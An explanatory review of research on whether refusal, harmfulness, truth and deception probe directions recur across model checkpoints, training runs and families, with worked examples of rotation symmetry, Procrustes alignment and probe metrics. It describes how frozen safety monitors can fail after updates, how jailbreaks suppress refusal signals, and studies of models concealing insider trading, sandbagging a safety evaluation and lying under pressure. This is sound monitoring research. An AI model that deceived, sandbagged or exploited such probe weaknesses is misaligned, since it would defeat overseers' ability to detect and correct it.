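# Do deception and refusal probe directions recur across checkpoints and training runs?

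## What a probe direction is and what it means for one to recur

A linear probe is a small classifier that works on a neural network's internal activity instead of its output. Researchers run a language model on labelled texts, record the vectors of numbers it computes along the way, and fit a weighted sum of those numbers that separates one label from the other. The weights define a direction in the space of vectors, and the probe scores a new text by how far its vector lies along that direction. Safety researchers use probes to look for signs that a request is harmful, a statement is false, or an answer is deceptive, which the model's output may not show. According to Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input.

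However, a probe is fit to the activations of one model, and developers often retrain and replace models. If the same direction recurs in the next model, a safety team can reuse its probe; otherwise, the team has to collect data and fit a new one, or risk running a monitor that no longer works. Whether directions recur has to be tested empirically, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as "the same direction".

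### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for that token. Each layer then adds the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network. Because layers add to the vector instead of overwriting it, researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

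An activation is the value of that vector at one layer and one token position. It has 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B. A single prompt yields one activation for every combination of layer and token, so anyone who fits a probe has to choose which activations to use. Chat models wrap each request in a template, which puts a few tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took their activations at these tokens, where the whole request is available. Tsatsos used no template and averaged activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt. Two studies of "the harm direction" may therefore be measuring different places in the same network.

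### Fitting a direction

Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of 4,096. Whether a prompt is harmful moves the first coordinate up or down by 1. An unrelated feature, such as prompt length, moves both coordinates by 2. Four prompts then give the following activations.

| Prompt | Activation | Score, difference of means | Score, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, long | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
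| Harmful, short | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| Harmless, long | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| Harmless, short | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The difference-of-means method subtracts the mean harmless activation from the mean harmful activation. The harmful mean is (1, 0) and the harmless mean is (−1, 0), so the difference, scaled to length one, is the direction (1, 0). A prompt's score is its first coordinate. The method recovers exactly the direction along which harmfulness moves the activations, but it classifies imperfectly because the long harmless prompt scores 1 and the short harmful one scores −1.

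Logistic regression fits the weights that best predict the labels. When a straight line can separate the classes, as here, and nothing penalises large weights, the fitted direction converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between them. That direction is (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) at length one. It separates the classes perfectly because subtracting the second coordinate from the first, as shown in the table, cancels out prompt length. For the same model and the same four prompts, this direction is 45 degrees from the difference of means, a cosine of 0.71. A penalty on large weights, which most software applies by default, turns it partway back towards the difference of means. Anyone who compares a difference-of-means direction from one training run with a logistic-regression direction from another will therefore find a discrepancy that training did not cause.

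The probe flags every prompt that scores at or above a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts it flags. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, call this pair of rates the operating point and study deployers who set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

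Most papers report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC). It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so chance is 0.5. The difference-of-means score orders three of the table's four harmful–harmless pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. The logistic score orders all four correctly, for an AUROC of 1.

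AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can stay the same while a monitor's false-positive rate changes. With a threshold of 2 on the difference-of-means scores, the probe flags only the long harmful prompt, so its false-positive rate is zero. If an update to the model raises every score by 2, the ordering is unchanged and AUROC stays at 0.75, but the long harmless prompt now scores 3 and the false-positive rate rises to 50%.

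### Where the truth and refusal directions came from

Two papers from October 2023 did much to make such directions prominent. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and found that true and false ones are linearly separated in the activation space of the larger LLaMA-2 models. They also identified the weakness of logistic regression shown in the example above. They proved that, with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, logistic regression finds the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix, a direction that tilts away from whatever else varies in the data.

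That tilt helps classification but can make the direction work less well for other uses. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false statements along each probe's direction and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is full conversion. For probes trained on statements about cities and tested on Spanish vocabulary, in the 13-billion-parameter model, difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two classified about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

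The other paper, *Representation Engineering* (2023) by Zou and colleagues, extracted directions it called reading vectors for honesty, morality, power-seeking and other concepts. Each vector was usually the main axis of variation among the differences between paired activations. Adding the honesty vector to a model's activations made it answer honestly, and subtracting it made the model lie. For utility, logistic regression gave the most accurate classifier, but strengthening or suppressing the direction it found had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of truth probe and again found logistic regression among the most accurate, along with a linear support vector machine. Difference-of-means probes were reasonably close.

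Arditi and colleagues applied the approach to refusal in 2024. They averaged activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, computed the difference between the two averages at every layer and every template position after the instruction, and kept the one candidate direction that best controlled refusal on held-out prompts. They then erased this direction by subtracting each activation's component along it at every layer and token. In the two-coordinate example, this turns (3, 2) into (0, 2). Across 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing the direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since challenged the claim that refusal has a single direction, finding distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal.

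### Four properties and their labels

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, so how a researcher sorts the examples determines what the probe detects. Researchers in this literature sort them by four properties.

| Property | What the label records | Example of a positive |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | What the model does with a request | The model declines to answer |
| Harmfulness | What the request is | "How can I kill a person?" |
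| Truthfulness | Whether a statement is true | "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" |
| Deception | Whether the output contradicts what the model represents as true | The model denies a fact that it states correctly when it has no reason to lie |

Refusal and harmfulness are easy to confuse because a well-trained chat model refuses nearly everything harmful and little else, and researchers do confuse them to a degree. The "refusal direction" of Arditi and colleagues separates harmful instructions from harmless ones, so strictly it is based on harmfulness labels. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, uses the same name for a contrast between requests the model refused and requests it complied with.

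Distinguishing harmfulness from refusal requires harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful requests clustered with other harmful requests. At the last token of the template, a few positions later, they clustered with other accepted requests. The team then appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and permitted only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness result is more convincing, because a push towards refusal might favour the word "No" regardless of how the model assesses the prompt.

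The difference matters for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) suppress the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. A refusal probe would miss those attacks, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch.

Similarly, a model can be untruthful without being deceptive. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest one states what it represents as true, even when it is mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded deception from their definition of truth, along with compliance, such as giving a wrong answer when a user asks for one. A truth probe can still help detect lies by flagging assertions that the model represents as false, but it can't flag an answer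 that misleads without stating a falsehood.

Even "what the model represents as true" can be defined in more than one way. A model playing a flat-earther will assert that the Earth is flat. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count this as a lie because they compare it with the answer the default assistant gives when it has no incentive to lie. A definition based on the active persona would not count it as one. The same team also showed that a probe may not track what its label names. Their truth probe scored an AUROC of 0.07 when correct answers broke a formatting instruction and incorrect ones followed it.

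### Seeds, checkpoints and families

Developers train a chat model in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the network to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on example requests paired with good replies, including refusals. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own replies when they score well, for instance when its code passes tests. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Some developers also distil, fine-tuning a model on text from a stronger one.

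Researchers can ask whether a direction recurs across three kinds of difference between models, the cleanest of which is the random seed. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took three one-billion-parameter base models for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models differed only in their pretraining seed, which set both the initial weights and the order of the data. The team then put every base model through the same safety training twice, using different post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models in all. Even runs with the same seed can still differ, because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly reproducible.

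Comparing checkpoints means comparing copies of one model's weights saved at different points in training. Each checkpoint is trained from the one before it, so there is some reason to expect coordinate 17 to keep its role from one to the next. Few models have public checkpoints from every stage of training. Reblitz-Richardson worked mainly with OLMo-3 because its developer, the research institute Ai2, releases them.

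Model families such as Llama and Qwen differ in architecture, training data, tokeniser and often the number of coordinates in their activation vectors. Cosine similarity is undefined between a vector of 4,096 numbers and one of 5,120, so studies that compare families need either a map between the two spaces or a measure that does not compare vectors at all.

### Four senses of recurrence

A second model could have the same activations on the four earlier prompts as the first model, but rotated by 90 degrees. The point (3, 2) becomes (−2, 3), the point (−1, −2) becomes (2, −1), and so on. The information is unchanged, but four reasonable tests of whether the direction recurs give different results.

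| Test | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | Cosine between the two difference-of-means directions as they stand | 0 |
| Cosine after alignment | The same cosine after the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's | 1 |
| Frozen probe | AUROC of the first model's logistic probe, unchanged, on the second model | 0.25 |
| Refitted probe | AUROC of a new logistic probe trained on the second model | 1 |

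A refitted probe can work perfectly even when its direction has zero cosine similarity with the original probe's direction. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) state the general rule that a change of coordinates changes the matching probe but not the score it gives each input. Real models also behave this way. Chang and colleagues found that refusal directions from separate pretraining runs were nearly orthogonal.

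The raw cosine is the strictest of the four and has to be compared with the values expected by chance. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.012 in OLMo-3. But activations spread unevenly over those dimensions, and when Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions that match the actual spread, 5% of the cosines exceeded 0.070. A few coordinates of the residual stream also take very large values and can dominate a cosine, so Tsatsos divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before comparing.

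Cosine after alignment tests whether two models have the same arrangement up to a rotation of the axes. The usual tool is Procrustes alignment, which uses both models' activations on the same inputs to find the best rotation or reflection. Chang and colleagues chose it because a rotation cannot create a direction that the source model lacks, though a more flexible map might.

Testing the frozen probe comes closest to measuring what an operator cares about, and the probe can still work when the cosine is low. Its score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along its weights, so movement at right angles to them has no effect. Tsatsos measured turns of 17 to 35 degrees between base models and their successors, but the unchanged probe's AUROC moved by no more than 0.027 on the main test set. A frozen probe can also get worse when the cosine is perfect. Suppose that in an updated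 model longer prompts lower the second coordinate, where before they raised it. The class means don't move and the raw cosine is exactly 1, but the old logistic probe's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75. AUROC also ignores the threshold, so a frozen probe that still ranks prompts well may have a quite different false alarm rate.

A refitted probe that works is the weakest evidence of recurrence, because it shows only that some direction in the new model separates the classes, not that this direction resembles the old one. Much of the work on lie detection offers this kind of evidence. In *Did you lie?* (2026), for example, Cooney, Africa and Irving trained new detectors for every model they tested. A refitted probe is still informative when compared with a frozen one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks,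 using probes for information given in the prompt. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting on fresh training data therefore avoided about half of the frozen probe's loss.

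## Why independently trained models need not share coordinates

Chang and colleagues found that refusal directions from different pretraining runs were nearly orthogonal. This may mean that each run learns refusal in its own way, but it may equally reflect an arbitrary choice of axes. A transformer's outputs do not depend on how the axes of its residual stream are oriented, so the training objective does not push two runs towards the same axes.

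### Rotating a model without changing its outputs

Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors while preserving lengths and angles. Its transpose Rᵀ undoes it. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that one can apply such a matrix to a transformer's whole residual stream without changing any output. In each attention or feed-forward block, an input matrix W_in multiplies the activation x, a nonlinear step follows, and an output matrix W_out produces the vector that the block adds to the stream. Keeping the outputs the same after the rotation requires four changes to the model.

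1. Multiply every stored embedding by R, so that the stream starts at Rx instead of x.
2. Replace each W_in with W_in Rᵀ. Since W_in Rᵀ Rx = W_in x, the nonlinear step receives the same numbers as before.
3. Replace each W_out with R W_out. The block now adds R times its old contribution, so the running sum is R times the old sum.
4. Replace the final matrix W_head, which turns the last activation into a score for each token, with W_head Rᵀ. The scores are the same as before.

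When a rotation R maps each activation x to Rx, it also rotates the class means, so a difference-of-means direction w becomes Rw. A probe refitted on the rotated model gives the same score as before, since (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. The original probe, applied without refitting, gives w·(Rx), which may be unrelated to that score. Two models with identical outputs can therefore have refusal directions at any angle to each other.

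The proof also has to cover the normalisation step between blocks. Root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm) divides an activation by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. But most models then multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale, which does depend on the axes. Folding these scales into the next W_in makes the symmetry exact without changing the model's function. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Ashkboos and colleagues fold the subtraction into the preceding W_out.

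*QuaRot* (2024) uses this freedom to rotate language models so that they run better with 4-bit numbers. If an operator switched to a rotated copy, the outputs would barely change, but a probe trained on the original model's residual stream would fail unless the operator also multiplied its weights by R.

The way models are initialized gives a reason to expect that training produces rotated copies, beyond the fact that such copies exist. Developers usually draw the initial weights from a normal distribution with no preferred axes, so every rotated version of a starting point is as likely as the original. Under plain gradient descent, with the scales folded in, a rotated start leads to the same final model, rotated. All orientations of the final model are then equally likely, and the directions from two runs are as unrelated as two random vectors.

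Real training departs from this in two ways. The usual optimiser, Adam, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and the learned scales act on individual coordinates. Both make some axes special, which may be why a few coordinates of the residual stream grow so large. These departures seem to have little effect on the overall orientation, at least in small models. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, could not distinguish the rotations between separately trained Pythia-70m models from uniformly random ones.

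Rotation is only one of the symmetries McCann lists. Reordering the attention heads or the feed-forward neurons also preserves the outputs. These changes do not affect the residual stream, but a probe that reads individual neurons would need its weights reordered in the same way. The number of coordinates is also partly arbitrary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how to embed a model in a wider residual stream without changing what it computes.

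### How large a cosine chance produces

If the two orientations are random, the cosine between two runs' directions is distributed like that between two random unit vectors in d dimensions. If the first axis is chosen to lie along one vector, the cosine is the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and have equal averages, so each averages 1/d. Positive and negative values of the cosine are equally likely, so its mean is zero, its variance is 1/d, and its standard deviation is 1/√d.

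The cosine between two random directions in 2,048 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.043 and 0.043. The standard deviation is 0.044 in 512 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096.

A raw cosine near zero therefore doesn't show whether the second model has an exact but rotated copy of the concept or lacks the concept entirely. A high cosine is far more informative, because in 2,048 dimensions a cosine of 0.5 is more than 20 standard deviations from zero, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

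This baseline assumes that directions are equally likely to point anywhere. When activations vary more along some axes than others, the effective number of dimensions is roughly the squared sum of the variances along the principal axes, divided by the sum of their squares. This number can be far below d, which raises the chance level. Reblitz-Richardson's stricter cutoff of 0.070 for OLMo-3 corresponds to several hundred effective dimensions instead of thousands. That correction suits checkpoints of one run, but two unrelated runs need not concentrate their variance on the same axes.

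### What identical outputs do determine

The rotation argument shows that a model's outputs do not determine its coordinates, but a set of theorems limits how much the coordinates can differ. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) considers models that compute next-token probabilities from f(x), the final activation for a context x, and g(y), a stored vector for each token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), as in standard language models. Suppose that two such models, with final activations f and f′, have the same width M and give identical probabilities for every token in every context. Suppose also that the differences between token vectors span all M dimensions in both models (the diversity condition). Then f′(x) = A f(x) for some invertible matrix A that is the same for all contexts.

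The proof starts from the log of the ratio between the probabilities of tokens a and b, which in each model is (g(a) − g(b))·f(x). The two models assign identical probabilities, so these products are also equal. M suitable pairs of tokens give M linear equations, L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between token vectors. Inverting L′ᵀ gives the map A. The diversity condition guarantees that this inverse exists. It needs at least M + 1 tokens, which GPT-2 easily has, with about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

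The theorem implies that any linear probe on one model's final activations has an exact counterpart on the other's. If the first probe has weights w, the counterpart has weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw and gives every input the same score. But if w is a difference of means, refitting the probe on the second model gives Aw. The two rules agree when A is a rotation, but not when A stretches some axes more than others, so the refitted probe may score inputs differently. Logistic regression without a penalty does find the counterpart, provided the classes overlap enough for it to have a finite solution.

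*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal width. Without these assumptions, identical outputs fix only the part of the final activation that affects predictions. For instance, if all token vectors have the same second coordinate, the second coordinate of f(x) can take any value without changing any probability. A probe that relies on that coordinate has no guaranteed counterpart in another model with the same outputs.

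They proved an all-or-none result for the part that does affect predictions. It concerns whether a linear classifier on a model's activation for a text alone can reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model gives when the text is followed by a question such as "Is the text written in English?" Under their conditions, this is possible either for every model with the same next-token distribution or for none. The same reasoning would apply to "Is this request harmful?", but only to the model's own answer, not to a human label that differs from it.

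Much of this may not carry over to real models. Marconato and colleagues note that two models would have identical outputs if both matched the true distribution of text perfectly, but real models can't do so because they have limited width and assign some probability to sequences that never occur. Their theorem also requires a shared vocabulary, which models from different families usually lack.

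The theorems cover only the final activation, which is a more serious limitation for safety probes because many of them read the middle of the network. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiability there as an open problem. In the one test on language models, Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were more linearly related across models than three earlier ones, which fits this concern.

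### When outputs are only nearly identical

Separate training runs never produce exactly the same probabilities, and the proof can fail even when the differences are small. Suppose one model gives the next token "cat" a probability of 0.999, "dog" 0.0009 and "spaceship" 0.0001, and a second model swaps the last two probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of the difference between distributions, is only 0.002. But the log ratio of "dog" to "spaceship", the kind of ratio the proof depends on, changes from 2.2 to −2.2.

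Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have nearly identical outputs without having similar activations. They constructed pairs of models that favour the same token in every context but arrange the tokens differently in activation space. Lengthening the token vectors concentrates nearly all the probability on the favoured token, which shrinks the KL divergence between the models' outputs without changing their activations. In their simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the two models' activations, after the best linear maps, never exceeded 0.001.

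It is unclear whether training produces such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final activations and found one in which trucks lay between cars and ships, and another in which they lay between cars and horses. The two had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1. This shows that models with equal performance can have different representations, but not that models with near-identical outputs can. On a synthetic task, wider networks learned more similar activations, which gives some reason to expect better agreement in large models.

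They also found a stricter condition that guarantees similar activations. It uses a distance that compares log probabilities, so rare tokens count. If that distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. For M = 2,048, the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.00024. The two-dimensional image classifiers had a much looser threshold of 0.25, but even they were too far apart to meet it. The theory therefore allows directions to recur up to a linear map but doesn't guarantee that they will, so researchers have to measure whether they do.

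### Why a fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's coordinates

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so the fine-tuned model begins with the parent's axes. Gradient descent also does little to rotate them. Rotating the whole model leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in those directions. The remaining drift comes from finite step sizes, Adam's separate scaling of each weight's update, and changes in what the model computes. Fine-tuning normally keeps all three small by using low learning rates and far fewer steps than pretraining.

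Measurements fit this account. When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model twice, the two refusal directions had a mean raw cosine of 0.947. The simplest explanation is that both models stayed close to the base model, although this cosine compares them only with each other. Tsatsos measured rotations between base models and their successors that correspond to cosines of 0.96 to 0.82. Longer training can rotate the axes further. McCann found a substantial rotation between an early checkpoint and the final checkpoint of one Pythia run, though it was much smaller than the rotation between runs.

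### Fitting a rotation between two models

To compare directions across runs, researchers first have to estimate the rotation. They run both models on the same prompts and subtract each model's mean activation, which gives pairs of centred activations xᵢ and yᵢ. They then use Procrustes alignment to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises the sum of squared distances between Rxᵢ and yᵢ.

R can be found in two steps, which *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) sets out for a similar problem. The first step adds up the products yᵢxᵢᵀ to get a matrix C. The second computes the singular value decomposition C = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is a stretch along the axes, and drops S to get R = UVᵀ.

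Here is an example with two coordinates, where the means are already zero.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model A, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, harmful | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| 2, harmless | (−2, 0) | (−1, −2) | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| 3, harmless | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| 4, harmful | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0.8, −0.6) |

In two dimensions, the tangent of the best rotation angle is the sum of x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ divided by the sum of x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. These sums are 8 and 6, so the angle is about 53 degrees, with cosine 0.6 and sine 0.8. Rotating model A by this angle reduces the total squared distance to model B from 10 to 2.

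The difference of means is (2, −1) in model A and (1, 1) in model B, and the raw cosine between them is 0.32. The rotation maps (2, −1) to (2, 1), which raises the cosine to 0.95. The remaining gap comes from a difference in shape that no rotation can remove.

According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the method requires equal numbers of coordinates, known correspondences between examples, and a relationship that preserves distances. Relative representations, which describe each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, don't require equal numbers of coordinates.

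Estimating R also requires enough varied data. With 500 prompts and one activation from each, C has at most 500 non-zero singular values, so in a 2,048-dimensional model the data leave R undetermined in more than 1,500 dimensions. Singular values near zero also make the solution numerically unstable, as *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) notes.

### Ruling out agreement that the map created

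An unrestricted linear map would fit the example perfectly, with a distance of zero and a cosine of 1. But in d dimensions, such a map can fit any d independent pairs exactly, whether or not they belong together. If someone mixed up the prompts and paired 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, the distance would still be zero, although the map would now send model A's harm direction to the exact opposite of model B's. The best orthogonal map would expose the error, because it would leave a distance of 7.6 instead of 2 and the aligned cosine would drop to −0.26.

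For this reason, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested whether a rotation alone could transfer a harm probe from Llama-3.1-8B to Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. The transferred probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out prompts. Fitting the rotation on deliberately mismatched prompts instead lowered the AUROC to 0.33, below chance.

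Perfect scores on easy prompts can hide differences, so they also held out the hardest category of prompts. On that category, the transported probe scored 0.75 and the target model's own probe scored 0.78. These similar drops are better evidence of a shared representation than the perfect scores.

A rotation can turn any direction into any other, although it can't make a small difference larger. If half the prompts used to fit the rotation are harmful and half harmless, the difference between the classes may be among the largest in both models, and the fit will tend to line up those differences even when the models share little else. Shuffling prompts across the whole set doesn't rule this out, because it scrambles the labels too. A better control would shuffle prompts within each class, which keeps the labels and destroys only the correspondence between individual prompts.

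A map can also be poor even when it is fitted on new prompts. Chang and colleagues used 512 instructions that they had not used to estimate the directions. They took activations at every token except the first, which gave 12,691 pairs, about half of them from chat-template tokens that are the same in every prompt. For one base model's fine-tuned copies, the transported direction had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 with the copy's own direction. When the team left out the template tokens, the cosine dropped to between 0.12 and 0.30. The close agreement therefore depended largely on the template, where the team had also measured the directions.

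A few very large coordinates can also dominate the fit, because Procrustes minimises squared distances. Bosco and Srinivasan standardise each coordinate before fitting, and Chang and colleagues added a fit on standardised coordinates as a check. The resulting map rescales the axes as well as rotating them, so it is slightly more flexible than a pure rotation.

Fitting once to mismatched pairs gives only one sample of the scores that chance can produce. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends shuffling the pairs many times and counting a similarity score only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. Chance scores depend on the models' width and depth, so the same score can be strong evidence of similarity for one pair of models and no evidence for another.

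## How much a direction varies within one checkpoint

Chang and colleagues found refusal directions about 19 degrees apart in two fine-tuned copies of one base model. That angle may reflect a difference between the models, but some of it may come from the measurement. Refitting a direction in a single model with different prompts, a different method or a different sample also gives a somewhat different direction. Comparisons between models need this variation within a single model as their baseline, and the variation is large for deception directions.

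### Two datasets, two directions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried two training datasets for probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, following Zou and colleagues, and the other consisted of responses to simple roleplaying scenarios. The team tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the evaluation datasets. The probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception. The team considered this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

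A high AUROC doesn't guarantee such a high detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on transcripts of tool-using Gemini agents, which were replayed through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to obtain activations. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, within the range that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported, but it caught only 18.9% of falsifying transcripts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 56.8% at 2%. When the detection rate changes this much with the threshold, two fits with nearly equal AUROCs can catch very different numbers of lies.

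Different datasets can also give different directions even when probes transfer well between them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares deception directions from two datasets in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one dataset, the system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. In the other, the system prompt gave the model only an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether the response was deceptive. At layer 35, averaged over the response, the difference-of-means directions from the two datasets had a cosine of 0.519 (59 degrees) for fabrication and 0.435 (64 degrees) for omission, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. Changing the dataset turned the deception direction about three times as far as a second fine-tuning run turned the refusal direction, although the models and concepts differ.

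Probes transferred despite that angle. A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception scored at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that this asymmetry may arise because a judge labelled the spontaneous responses by their content, while the prompt alone determined the labels of the instructed ones. A probe trained on instructed data can therefore succeed by detecting the instruction.

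The cosine also depended on where Luikham measured it. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, it fell to 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. These low cosines may not be just noise, even though a probe for spontaneous deception barely worked there (AUROC 0.604). Subtracting the spontaneous fabrication direction from this position turned 86% of fabricated answers honest, against an average of 35% for random directions. The test used few scenarios, but it suggests that the best position for detecting deception may not be the best one for changing it.

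### Which choices matter most

Most researchers who fit a deception probe choose a prompt, a set of training texts, a layer and a rule for averaging tokens. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of these choices. They gave the model the same factual statement under two system prompts, such as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the same prompt with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They then trained a logistic regression to tell from the activations which prompt preceded the statement. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

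They used analysis of variance to divide the differences in AUROC among the four choices, and repeated the exercise on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares measure variation in performance, and performance can stay the same even when the direction changes. They also depend on how widely the team varied each choice. The prompts described many kinds of dishonesty, while the training texts were all collections of simple facts. Each fact appears under both prompts and so gives no information about the label, so one would expect the choice of facts to matter little.

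In other setups, the choice of tokens matters a great deal. In one informal test on Llama-3.2-3B, probes trained on roleplaying and applied to sandbagging had an AUROC of 0.22 with activations averaged over the whole response and 0.58 with only the last four tokens.

The default prompt pair, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, did badly on some of the ten evaluation datasets. On one part of the MASK benchmark, where models face pressure to contradict facts they know, its AUROC was 0.374, so the probe gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies more often than not. A prompt pair about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Averaged over all ten datasets, the default pair scored 0.689 and the best single pair 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset gave 0.797, but the team chose these pairs after seeing the results, which inflates the figure.

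Natarajan and colleagues checked in two ways how much of the gain was real. First, they chose the best of 16 pairs on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. Second, they generated test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe written for a given kind ranked among the top three in 8 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance. Prompts therefore do pick out somewhat different things, but their labels don't reliably indicate what a probe will detect.

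### The fitting method and the measure of similarity

Difference of means doesn't always work better than logistic regression for changing a model's behaviour, although it did in Marks and Tegmark's results. Informal experiments on several model families compared the effects of erasing each direction. In Gemma-2, erasing the logistic-regression direction reduced refusals, but erasing the difference of means raised them by 3 percentage points. In Llama-3, erasing either direction reduced refusals. Erasing the difference of means also reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but erasing the logistic-regression direction had no clear effect on it. Difference of means probably fails in some cases because the positive and negative examples also differ in formality or length. It includes whatever differs on average, so erasing it may mostly remove the unrelated feature.

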